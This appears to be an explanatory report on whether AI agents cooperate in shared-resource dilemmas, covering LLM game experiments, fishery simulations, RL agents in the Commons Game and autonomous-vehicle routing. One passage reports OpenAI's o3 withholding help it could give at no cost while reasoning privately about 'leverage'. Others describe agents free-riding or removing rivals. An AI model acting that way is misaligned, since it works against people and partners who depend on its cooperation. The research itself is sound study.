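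Copies of o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and 69% of their contributions were five tokens or fewer. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7, about as much as people in an earlier experiment (18.3). But the average contribution of o3-mini, a reasoning model with adjustable effort, rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This does not fit a simple link between more reasoning and more selfishness, although the high setting had only one run.

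That run also showed that larger contributions do not always leave the players better off. The agents earned 37 tokens per round, fewer than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Each punishment cost the punisher one token and the target three, and this setting had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards of any model.

DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3% of Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemmas, but here it contributed 14.3 of its 20 tokens and never free-rode. So a model's score in one game is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

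### Models that cooperate too readily

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three older language models play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave readily when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated.

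Forgiveness was a mistake in this experiment because the opponent chose its moves at random and did not respond to the models' moves, so defecting always earned more. The prompt told the models to get the most points in the long run, so they cooperated either out of a habit of being nice or because they misread the opponent.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports a similar result for newer open-source models. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time. The models' partners had no memory and could not have repaid them.

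The amount of history a model is given can also change whether it cooperates. Facing an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 kept defecting when given only the last ten rounds, but returned to full cooperation when given the whole game. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports the opposite effect in GPT-OSS-20B, which, when answering without explicit reasoning, cooperated 99% of the time with one past round and 25% with 80. Gemma 3 12B and two Llama models almost always cooperated at every history length. A short test may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will behave with a partner it deals with for months.

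### Newer models

Larger tests in 2026 weakened the case that reasoning itself makes models selfish. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than whether the model could reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version 26.5%. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and its thinking version were within a percentage point of each other.

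The cooperation rates, from 1.5% to 71.5%, are not fully comparable across models. Opus 4.6 and the other most capable models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination, while the cheaper models also played each other. But rates still differed widely among models that faced the same range of partners. For example, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%.

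A company's next model may also cooperate more or less than its last. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

Many of the newer models cooperate conditionally, a strategy recommended in the theory of repeated games. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. The models differ most in the last round of games whose length is known in advance. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, the last round, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten.

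de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found the same split in October with 20-round games. They paired Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with scripted partners. Generous partners rewarded cooperation and often overlooked defection, while extortionate ones cooperated just enough to keep the other side cooperating and took the larger share. The models cooperated 91.2% of the time with the generous partners and 17.7% with the extortionate ones. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini's choice depended partly on the partner's reputation.

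They also included a game in which cooperating always earns a higher score, so there is no dilemma. An earlier generation of models cooperated in it only about 60% of the time, but the newer ones always did. Some of the defection in older experiments may therefore have come from misunderstanding the game.

These results are encouraging for sustained cooperation, but an important limit is that the scripted partners never learned. They never worked out, for example, that GPT-5.2 would defect at the end. A partner that learned this could defect one round earlier, and cooperation might then unravel backward from the last round, as backward induction predicts.

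### What an instruction to maximise points does

Whether defection counts as a failure depends on the model's goal. A model told to maximise its own points should defect in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models do defect in this game, and they may just be following their instructions correctly.

Over several rounds, the same instruction can favour cooperation. In Affonso's version of the game, R is 3, T is 5, S is 0 and P is 1. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, a player earns 14 points by always defecting, 30 by always cooperating, and 32 by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round. A model that maximises its points would behave much as Gemini 3 Pro did. Cooperating in the last round too would earn two points fewer, which an owner might gladly accept if the partner, or anyone the partner talks to, could turn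 up again.

Such an instruction cannot explain the free-riding in the 2025 studies, because neither prompt contained one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal, and Li and Shirado described only the rules and said that everything else was uncertain, so the models had to supply their own goal. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o's last written reasoning step was to "ensure self-interest", which the prompt had not asked for. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a starker case, in which OpenAI's o3 withheld help that it could have given without any loss to itself. Its private reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position", although the task involved no market. This was not a social dilemma by the payoff tests, because o3 had nothing to gain by refusing.

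These studies used different models and games as well as different instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the instruction. A study could isolate it by having the same model play the same game with and without the instruction. Affonso planned to vary the goal but did not do so at scale. Until someone does, an owner choosing an agent should test it with the instruction it will receive in use, such as "get the lowest price", over many rounds and against partners that can adapt.

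## Shared natural resources

A common-pool resource, such as a fish stock, grazing land or groundwater, is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. When two farmers share a well, one who pumps heavily harms the other, who knows who did it and can respond. On a fishing ground with hundreds of boats, each boat loses only a little to any other, so none has much reason to respond alone. Since 2017, researchers have tested whether learning agents deplete simulated resources of this kind.

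### Why a shared lake empties

Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Five agents fish it once a month, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each takes 10 tons from the full lake, the remaining 50 double and fill it again. They can repeat this indefinitely, catching 600 tons a year, or 120 each.

If each takes 12 tons, they catch 60 in the first month and leave 40, which grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month they try to catch 60 tons, but only 40 remain, and they empty the lake. Their total is 160 tons, or 32 each, so taking a fifth more each month has reduced their catch for the year by nearly three-quarters. A single agent can cause the same collapse by taking 20 tons while the other four take 10 each, because the monthly catch is again 60.

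That agent also harms itself. If the five divide the last 40 tons in proportion to what each tries to catch, it ends the year with 53 tons instead of 120. But an agent can gain by taking slightly too much if the others help make up for it. An extra ton caught this month leaves one ton less to double, so the lake starts the next month two tons short. If all five refill it by catching 0.4 tons less each that month, the agent that took the extra ton is still 0.6 tons ahead, while the other four have lost 1.6 tons between them. A sole owner would not take the extra ton, because it would lose two tons later. With two users, the one that takes it breaks even, and the gain from taking it grows with the number of users.

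If nobody cuts back, the shortfall doubles every month, from 2 tons to 64, and the lake is empty in the seventh month. So a sustainable quota protects this lake only if the agents also notice a breach and correct it quickly.

Agents that know the end date are also tempted to take more in the final month. An agent that takes 10 tons a month from January through November and 60 in December, while the others still take 10, finishes the year with 170 tons.

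### Hardin's prediction and Ostrom's evidence

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known version of this reasoning in his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". Each herder on a shared pasture keeps all the profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) point out in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that even an agent that foresees this outcome cannot change it by holding back alone.

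The same paper notes that real communities often do better than this theory predicts. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom assembled much of the evidence, notably in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She found that people who depend on a resource can make their own rules for it, watch each other and settle disputes. In some lobster fisheries, for example, fishers have divided the water into territories. According to Hertz and colleagues, the rules of long-lasting fisheries mostly govern where, when and how people may fish, rather than how much they may take. One likely reason is that neighbours can more easily see that a boat is in the wrong place than measure its catch.

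Hardin assumes that anyone may use the pasture and that its users make no rules. Ostrom's cases show that users can sometimes limit access and make rules themselves. But cases that lasted cannot show how often communities succeed. Finding that out requires examining the resources themselves.

### The state of fish stocks

Fishing and fish farming support more than 600 million livelihoods, according to *SOFIA 2026*, the latest world report from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The wild catch was about 92 million tonnes in 2024 and has stayed between 86 and 94 million since the late 1980s.

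*Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* (Wyke, 2026) reports that the FAO classes 62.4% of fish stocks as biologically sustainable and 37.6% as overfished. The sustainable share was 64.5% two years earlier, but part of the fall comes from changes in method and the inclusion of new stocks. Larger stocks tend to be in better condition, so sustainable stocks supply 72.6% of the catch by volume.

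The share of fish stocks that are sustainable varies widely by region. All 15 stocks that the FAO monitors in the Antarctic are sustainable, compared with 58 of 127 in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. In the United States, the government's overfishing list shrank this year from 23 stocks to 15, the fewest ever, out of 522 that the fisheries agency tracks (Cooke, 2026, *Number of stocks on NOAA's overfishing list drops to an all-time low*).

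Wyke attributes the contrast mainly to management. He writes for the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries and has an interest in that conclusion. Regions with weak management also tend to fish harder, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of management from that of fishing pressure. Tuna stocks are better evidence that management helps. Tuna cross national borders, which should make restraint especially difficult, yet international bodies set rules for catching them and just over 91% of assessed stocks are sustainable.

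Better management worldwide might raise the wild catch from 92 to 95 million tonnes, a gain of only about 3%. But that figure doesn't include the fish that people would lose if more stocks declined.

### Learners that shut others out

The agents on the lake choose only how much to take, while those in Perolat and colleagues' Commons Game can move around and interfere with each other. As in Commons Harvest, apples regrow more slowly as a patch empties and not at all once it is bare. Agents can also fire a beam like the one in Gathering, which here removes a rival from play for 25 time steps. Each agent learns separately, using a form of Q-learning, and earns reward only for the apples it collects itself.

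Because no single score can describe how such a group is doing, the researchers used four measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples that all the agents together collect per time step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when all agents collect the same amount.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect apples. A late average means that the supply lasted.
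- Peace is the average number of agents in play at any time.

All four count only the players. The first three also work for the lake, with months as time steps:

| Monthly catch | Total for the year | Efficiency (tons a month) | Equality | Sustainability (average month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents take 10 tons each | 600 | 50 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Five agents take 12 tons each | 160 | 13.3 | 1 | 2 |
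| One takes 20, four take 10 | 160 | 13.3 | 0.87 | 2 |

Equality is 1 − Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ), where Rᵢ is agent i's total, N is the number of agents and the first sum runs over every ordered pair. In the last row, the greedy agent catches 53.3 tons and the others catch 26.7 each. The eight ordered pairs that include the greedy agent each differ by 26.7 tons, which adds up to 213. Dividing by 2 × 5 × 160 gives 0.13, so equality is 0.87. One measure is not enough, because five agents can ruin a lake with perfect equality, as in the second row.

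In the Commons Game, learning at first made the group worse off. For about 900 rounds of training, the agents wandered about, picked whatever apples they came across and left plenty to regrow. Once they became good at harvesting, they stripped the map about halfway through each round, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. The totals began to recover at about round 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above their original level.

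The recovery came from agents learning to remove rivals with the beam, not from restraint. They did this at first when apples were scarce and later when they were fairly plentiful. With several agents out of play at any time, fewer were harvesting and the apples could regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents' behaviour was much less sustainable.

In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map. The agent with the beam collected more apples than they did. Its behaviour fits the calculation for the lake, because a sole owner bears the whole loss from overharvesting. Perolat and colleagues also found that an agent alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably.

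When all the agents had the beam, the layout of the map affected how equally they shared the apples. A walled region with a single entrance was easy to defend. The first agent to learn to do so could keep most of the apples for a long time, and on one map the others never caught up.

Exclusion therefore protected the apples at the expense of the agents who were shut out. The agents were also more aggressive than was best for the group. By late in training, their dilemma was about fighting instead of harvesting. Each agent did better by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the group collected the most when seven of them did not use it.

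People in laboratory games with a similar layout have also divided the resource into territories, which suggests that the result is not specific to Q-learning. But Perolat's agents could not talk, bargain or appeal to an official, while Ostrom's communities relied on all three.

### Language models on the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a test for language models based on the lake described above, with two mathematically equivalent versions about a pasture and a polluted river. Each month, five copies of a model choose their catches privately, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. A run lasts at most twelve months and ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons.

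The results are dated, because much stronger models have replaced all the models tested. GPT-4o lasted the full year in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. Each rate comes from only 15 runs, so GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4-turbo amounts to two runs. Agents using smaller models such as Llama 3 8B emptied the resource in the first month and averaged 20 units each, which is one-fifth of a full lake.

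Much of this was probably incompetence, although it looks like Hardin's tragedy. An agent that empties the lake in January gives up 100 tons of its own catch later in the year. Piatti and colleagues also asked models to choose a sustainable catch in isolation, and even the best did so at most 30% of the time. A model's score on that test closely predicted how long its group survived (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit).

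Conversation helped the stronger models conserve the resource. Among the four that had survived in more than 10% of runs, overuse rose by 22% when the researchers removed conversation. In most messages, the agents exchanged information or negotiated limits, and in only about 1% did they make excuses or threaten punishment. But the agents first talked after the first catch, so conversation could not help a group that had already emptied the lake.

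Cooperation was also vulnerable to selfish newcomers. After four GPT-4o agents had fished together for three months, the researchers added a fifth, told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell from 66 units to 35. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

#### "What if everybody did that?"

Moral philosophers use the term universalization for asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Piatti and colleagues applied this idea by adding a sentence to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups then survived four months longer on average, and each agent collected 29 more units.

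The "certain amount" was the sustainable limit, which the program had already calculated. The sentence therefore gave the agents both a moral consideration and the answer to arithmetic that many of them got wrong. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the answer mattered. It repeated the fishery version with three runs per model. GPT-4o survived every run even without the sentence, but it fished too cautiously and caught only 71 tons per agent. With the sentence, it caught 116. A purely moral appeal to restraint would hardly have made it fish more. An experiment that gave some agents only the limit and others only the moral question could measure the two effects separately.

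The reproduction otherwise matched the original on which models passed. GPT-4-turbo and a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, lasted twelve months in every run and caught almost exactly the calculated limit of 120 tons per agent. GPT-4o-mini failed in the first month without the sentence and reached 120 tons with it.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents with one GPT-4o-mini survived every run, because the weaker model overfished at first and then agreed to a limit. One run in three survived with two GPT-4o-mini agents in the group, and none survived with three. Strong partners were not always enough, since four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini lasted less than four months on average. An agent's record among copies of itself may therefore show its owner little about how it will do among other people's agents.

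### Leaders and laws

Later studies added institutions of the kind Ostrom described. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) modified GovSim so that four of eight agents stood for election in each of six rounds. The candidates' personalities ranged from altruistic to competitive, and each candidate proposed a policy for the coming harvest. Fish stocks grew by a random factor between 1 and 3, so the agents could no longer rely on the stock doubling.

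Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. But elections were not the only difference between the groups, because leaders also published a plan before the first harvest, and some had instructions to care about the group.

A good permanent leader did better still in the main GPT-4o test:

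| Group | Total catch | Rounds survived (of 6) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

The prosocial leader had instructions to value both its own reward and the group's. Elections are useful when nobody knows in advance which candidate is prosocial. The voters mostly chose well, and competitive candidates often received no votes. The competitive candidates still fished and took far more than the others, which is one reason elected groups shared the catch less equally.

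Leaders in this study could only guide the others, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let agents write binding laws. Five agents fished the same lake, and each needed 7 tons a month to survive. Any agent that fell short and had no savings was out of the game for good. After each harvest, the agents could propose laws as short computer programs, which might cap catches, impose fines, move savings or expel a member. A checker tested each proposal, the agents voted, and the laws that passed ran automatically from then on.

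Rehm ran eight models five times each under three conditions. The main outcome was whether the group lasted twelve months without anyone starving.

| Condition | Sustainable catch at the end | Five agents need | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, 12 of the 40 matched pairs of runs succeeded only with laws, and 3 succeeded only without them. If laws made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, which made a chance finding more likely. Correcting for this raises the p-value to .211, so the improvement is promising but could easily be due to chance.

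Under fatal scarcity, the lake could feed four agents but not five. Agents often proposed expelling someone but then voted the proposal down. Across the three conditions, proposals whose preview named the victim passed only 1.6% of the time. In a separate test on one fixed law, 8% of votes favoured the law when the preview named the victim, compared with 55% when the expulsion would come later. The agents' votes depended heavily on how the ballot described the law.

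Starting with 100 tons in a common treasury raised success under fatal scarcity to 27.5%, and so did letting the models reason at length. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members, while all eleven that succeeded with longer reasoning did so by expelling members. Those groups still counted as successful because Rehm's measure treats starvation as failure but not expulsion. An assessment of collective welfare would have to include the expelled agents too.

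### From simulated lakes to real ones

The simulations leave out much of what makes real fisheries difficult to manage. The five agents on the lake know how many fish there are, how fast they multiply and what everyone caught last month. Real managers have to estimate stocks, and the FAO finds that data on many small tuna stocks are too poor for reliable assessment. Some boats fish illegally or do not report their catch, and warming seas are moving fish across borders. Real fish stocks may also take years to recover, so managers may learn of a mistake much later than the agents do.

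The simulations also represent only some of the rules that real communities use. GovSim's agents can discuss how much to take, but they have no separate fishing grounds, seasons or types of net to regulate. Perolat's agents have territory but cannot talk. A simulation with both territory and discussion would be a better test of Ostrom's findings.

Small changes in wording can also alter the results. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house in which agents had to remove rubbish, keeping the mathematics the same. Of eight models that had failed on the lake, five lasted the full year in every run of this version. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a passage to GovSim's instructions about how the agents regarded each other. Groups generally did better when the passage described friendly relations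 than when it described hostile ones. Even describing relations as neutral produced different results from leaving the passage out. A survival rate on the lake therefore reflects both the model and the instructions it was given.

Failure in these tests is more informative than success. If an agent empties a simulated lake whose rules it knows exactly, its owner has good reason not to trust it with a real one. An agent that passes has shown only that it can do the arithmetic and keep an agreement under easy conditions. Comparisons within a study are more useful than the rates themselves. Several suggest that agents need to know the limit and talk before the first harvest, and that a few heavy users can cancel the benefit of the others' restraint.

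For now, the case for cooperative agents in this field rests mainly on a forecast. All of these experiments were simulations, and no agent controlled a real catch, pasture or well. In the fisheries that the FAO describes, governments and international bodies set the limits. Agents that already face such choices are more likely to be found in household electricity, where software can decide when a home draws power from a shared grid. In fishing, agents could contribute to the dilemma without being put in charge of the stock. If many skippers planned their trips with software designed to maximize each owner's catch, the programs could together deplete a fishing ground even though each only gave advice.

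## Road traffic

Drivers share road space much as fishers share a lake, except that the space is available again as soon as the traffic clears. Each driver delays other people, often many strangers by only a few seconds each. The strangers can't tell who delayed them and may never meet that driver again, so conditional cooperation, which can sustain restraint between two farmers, is hardly possible.

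Learning agents could affect traffic by choosing routes or controlling a car's speed. The studies of learned routing below are all simulations, but researchers have tested speed control with real cars, first on a closed track and then on a busy American highway.

### Selfish routes and the best routes

Traffic is in a Wardrop equilibrium, named after the transport researcher John Wardrop, when no driver could arrive sooner by switching routes. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which each driver minimises their own travel time. The system optimum is the pattern of traffic with the lowest total travel time.

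A standard example of the difference goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city centre every morning. A long, wide road always takes 60 minutes. A short, narrow one takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The short road is never slower, so selfish drivers all take it, and each spends 60 minutes. If they split evenly, half would spend 60 minutes and half 30, an average of 45.

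If x is the share on the short road, the average time is

x × 60x + (1 − x) × 60 = 60(x² − x + 1)

which is lowest when x is 1/2. The price of anarchy is the total cost when everyone acts selfishly, divided by the lowest total cost possible. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3.

The even split leaves nobody worse off than the equilibrium does, but selfish drivers do not keep to it, because anyone on the long road can save 30 minutes by switching. The drivers could share the gain by alternating between the roads, so that each averages 45 minutes. By the payoff tests described earlier, this is a dilemma of greed without fear. A driver who always takes the short road while the others alternate averages 30 minutes instead of 45. But a driver who alternates while everyone else always takes the short road loses no time, because both roads then take an hour.

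### The delay a driver causes

Each driver who joins the short road adds 0.06 minutes, or 3.6 seconds, to the journey of everyone else on it. When all 1,000 drivers use it, each one adds almost an hour in total to the others' journeys. This delay is an externality, a burden that a party's action places on others and that the party does not bear.

The same result follows from the formula. Travel on the short road contributes 60x² to the average time, and the derivative of 60x² is 120x. Half of that, 60x, is the extra driver's own travel time, and the other half is the delay to everyone else, which the routing studies below call the driver's marginal cost. If drivers counted both halves, they would compare 120x for the short road with 60 for the long road. These are equal when x is 1/2, so counting the marginal cost restores the optimum.

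A toll equal to the marginal cost would have this effect on selfish drivers, which is the reasoning behind road charging. A developer can instead build the cost into a car's reward:

reward = −(own travel time) − β × (delay to others)

The weight β sets how much the delay to others counts. Drivers in Pigou's example are indifferent between the roads when 60x(1 + β) = 60, so x = 1/(1 + β).

| Weight on delay to others (β) | Share on the short road | Average journey (minutes) |
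|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60.0 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 55.0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 46.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 45.0 |
| 2 | 33% | 46.7 |

In this example a small weight already helps, and the best weight is exactly 1.

### How much selfish routing can cost

Adding a road can make every journey longer, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. Suppose two routes lead into a city, each with a narrow road and a wide one. A wide road always takes 60 minutes, and a narrow one takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of all drivers on it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. Drivers split evenly, and each spends 30 + 60 = 90 minutes.

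The city then builds a bridge from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, and crossing it takes no time. Drivers can now use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Since a narrow road never takes more than 60 minutes, every driver does this, and with all the traffic on the narrow roads, every journey takes 120 minutes. Closing the bridge would save each driver half an hour. The price of anarchy with the bridge is 120/90, again 4/3.

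In *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002), Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that 4/3 is the worst case for any network in which delays are linear, meaning that a road with traffic f takes a + bf minutes, where a and b are not negative. A short proof compares the traffic f on each road in equilibrium with the traffic g on the same road in the optimum:

1. At the equilibrium travel times, every driver already has the quickest route. If the drivers moved to the optimal routes and those times stayed fixed, their total time could not fall. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the sum of g(a + bf) over all roads.
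2. On each road, g(a + bf) exceeds the optimal cost, g(a + bg), by bg(f − g). This excess is largest when g is half of f, where it equals bf²/4. That is at most a quarter of the road's equilibrium cost, f(a + bf).
3. Adding up the roads, the equilibrium total is at most the optimal total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Three-quarters of the equilibrium total is then at most the optimal total, so the ratio cannot exceed 4/3.

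Real delays often rise more steeply than in Pigou's example as a road fills up. If the short road took 60x⁴ minutes, selfish drivers would still average 60 minutes, but the best split would average 27.9, and the price of anarchy would be 2.15.

The loss also depends on how many people travel. With 500 drivers in the original example, all of them should take the short road, and selfish drivers do so anyway, so no time is lost. With 2,000, selfish drivers average 60 minutes and the best split averages 52.5, so the price of anarchy is only 1.14.

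Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong estimated the loss on real street networks in *Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2008). At the worst traffic volumes, selfish routing lengthened journeys by about 30% in Boston, 28% in New York and 24% in London. They also found streets whose closure would shorten journeys, as in Braess's example. The calculations cover traffic between one origin and one destination in each city and assume that drivers reach equilibrium. They suggest how large the loss could be on real street layouts, but it was not measured in actual traffic.

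### Cars that learn routes

Selfish drivers might end up at an equilibrium, but learning agents may not reach it. A research group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków has studied this in a series of simulations. Each vehicle makes the same trip every simulated day and chooses among a few routes. At first all the drivers are simulated humans, who learn from past travel times, and then some switch to autonomous cars that use reinforcement learning. In the group's software, which Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) describe in *RouteRL*, autonomous cars accelerate and join traffic exactly as human-driven ones do, so any difference in the results comes from the choice of route.

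*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) used a simple network with 22 drivers and two routes. Drivers on the shorter route had to give way at a junction to drivers on the longer one. It was best for everyone to take the shorter route, and once they did, nobody gained by leaving it. The human drivers settled on that route and took 53.1 seconds on average. Ten of them then switched to selfish learning cars.

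A single learning car found the right route with every method tested. When ten cars learned at once, five of seven standard methods failed to settle in 8,000 simulated days, or nearly 22 years, and the average journey for all drivers rose to between 67 and 72 seconds. The other two methods settled, and journeys averaged 54.0 and 57.4 seconds. When the human drivers could also change routes in response, those averages rose to 72.3 and 70.1 seconds.

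This was a failure of learning, since the selfish outcome and the best outcome could have been the same. Agents in Externality Mushrooms also missed their own best strategy. But other road users face the same delay whatever its cause. Developers could avoid this delay by training cars entirely in simulation, but Psarou and colleagues argue that current simulators do not model human route choice well enough for that.

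Including the delay a car causes others in its reward can make learning easier. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) measured this delay, the car's marginal cost, on the same small network by rerunning the day without that car. Across three learning methods, adding it to the reward cut the learning cars' average journey from 62–66 seconds to 58–59 seconds. Human drivers' averages fell from 64–70 seconds to about 51 seconds.

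The benefit nearly vanished on a map of a real town, Saint-Arnoult, where the selfish and best traffic patterns differ. With ten learning cars among 111 vehicles, total travel time fell from 27,494 seconds to 27,489, or about 0.02%. That is less than the variation between runs with selfish cars.

### Who gains when cars route selfishly

Selfish learning cars can speed up traffic as a whole. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör and replaced 377 of them with learning cars. Selfish cars cut their travel times by 4.57%, while human drivers' times rose by 0.70%. Average travel time across all vehicles fell by 0.96%. The cars gained by crowding onto the best routes, and some human drivers gave up routes they had preferred. Part of the gain probably came from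 the simulated human drivers choosing partly at random.

The same study included altruistic cars, which were rewarded only for lowering the average travel time of everyone on the road at about the same time. These cars lengthened their own journeys by 23%, shortened human drivers' by 0.27% and raised the overall average by 7%. One likely reason is that a single car's route barely changes an average over many vehicles, so the car learns little from the reward about whether it chose well. Marginal cost avoids this problem because it isolates one car's effect.

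*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) tested marginal cost in more detail. It simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt, each with a choice of four routes. After 300 days of human driving, 40% of the drivers switched to autonomous cars. The remaining drivers stopped learning at that point and kept choosing routes with the same probabilities as before. Each autonomous car learned separately for 10,000 simulated days, and the researchers then measured travel times over another 100 days.

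The table shows the change in average travel time compared with before the cars arrived. A plus sign means shorter journeys, and the ± figures are standard deviations across repeated runs. Cars that counted the delay to others gave it a weight of 0.1.

| Cars that count delay to others | Human drivers (%) | Autonomous cars (%) | All vehicles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66 ± 0.19 | +3.74 ± 0.75 | +0.50 ± 0.41 |
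| All | −1.06 ± 0.17 | +3.79 ± 0.71 | +0.88 ± 0.39 |
| The most influential 40% | −1.25 ± 0.17 | +3.78 ± 0.73 | +0.76 ± 0.38 |
| The most influential 10% | −1.50 ± 0.19 | +3.78 ± 0.74 | +0.61 ± 0.40 |
| A random 10% | −1.60 ± 0.18 | +3.75 ± 0.72 | +0.54 ± 0.39 |

When all the cars counted the delay to others, human drivers' loss shrank by more than a third, though they were still worse off than before the cars arrived. This reduction of 0.6 percentage points is the clearest result, because it is about three times the spread between runs. The cars' own improvement was only 0.05 points, or 0.3 seconds on a ten-minute journey, which is far smaller than the spread. Psarou and colleagues conclude that the cars did better, and report that this held across cities and repeated runs, but a safer reading is that consideration for others did not leave the cars as a group noticeably worse off.

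Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 did more harm than good. It reduced human drivers' loss by another 0.1 points, but it cut the cars' gain by 1.3 points and the gain for all vehicles by 0.5, which eliminated the advantage over selfish routing. Larger weights were also counterproductive in Provins, the other town in the study.

This conflicts with Pigou's example, in which every increase up to a weight of 1 helps. The example assumes that drivers know their marginal cost exactly and settle into equilibrium. The cars in Ingolstadt had to learn this cost from simulated traffic while hundreds of other cars were also changing routes. Removing one car can change who reaches a junction first, which can delay or speed up many others. A heavier weight may therefore have made the reward noisier, although the study did not test this explanation. A developer would have to tune the weight for each city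 rather than take it from theory.

### When only some cars are considerate

Measuring marginal cost takes a lot of computing. Each of the 414 cars needed an extra simulation for every day of training, more than four million in all. The researchers therefore tried giving the social reward only to the cars whose route choices most affected total travel time. They identified these cars by sampling 800,000 combinations of routes. Giving the social reward to only the most influential 40% kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers and required about 40% fewer extra simulations.

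When only the most influential 10% had the social reward, their own journeys became 0.18% longer, while the selfish cars' journeys became 4.21% shorter. About 40 cars therefore gave up the benefit of automation to reduce human drivers' loss from 1.66% to 1.50%. They may have given up less than it appears, because cars that strongly affect traffic may have had less to gain in the first place. The study does not report how the same cars did when all of them were selfish.

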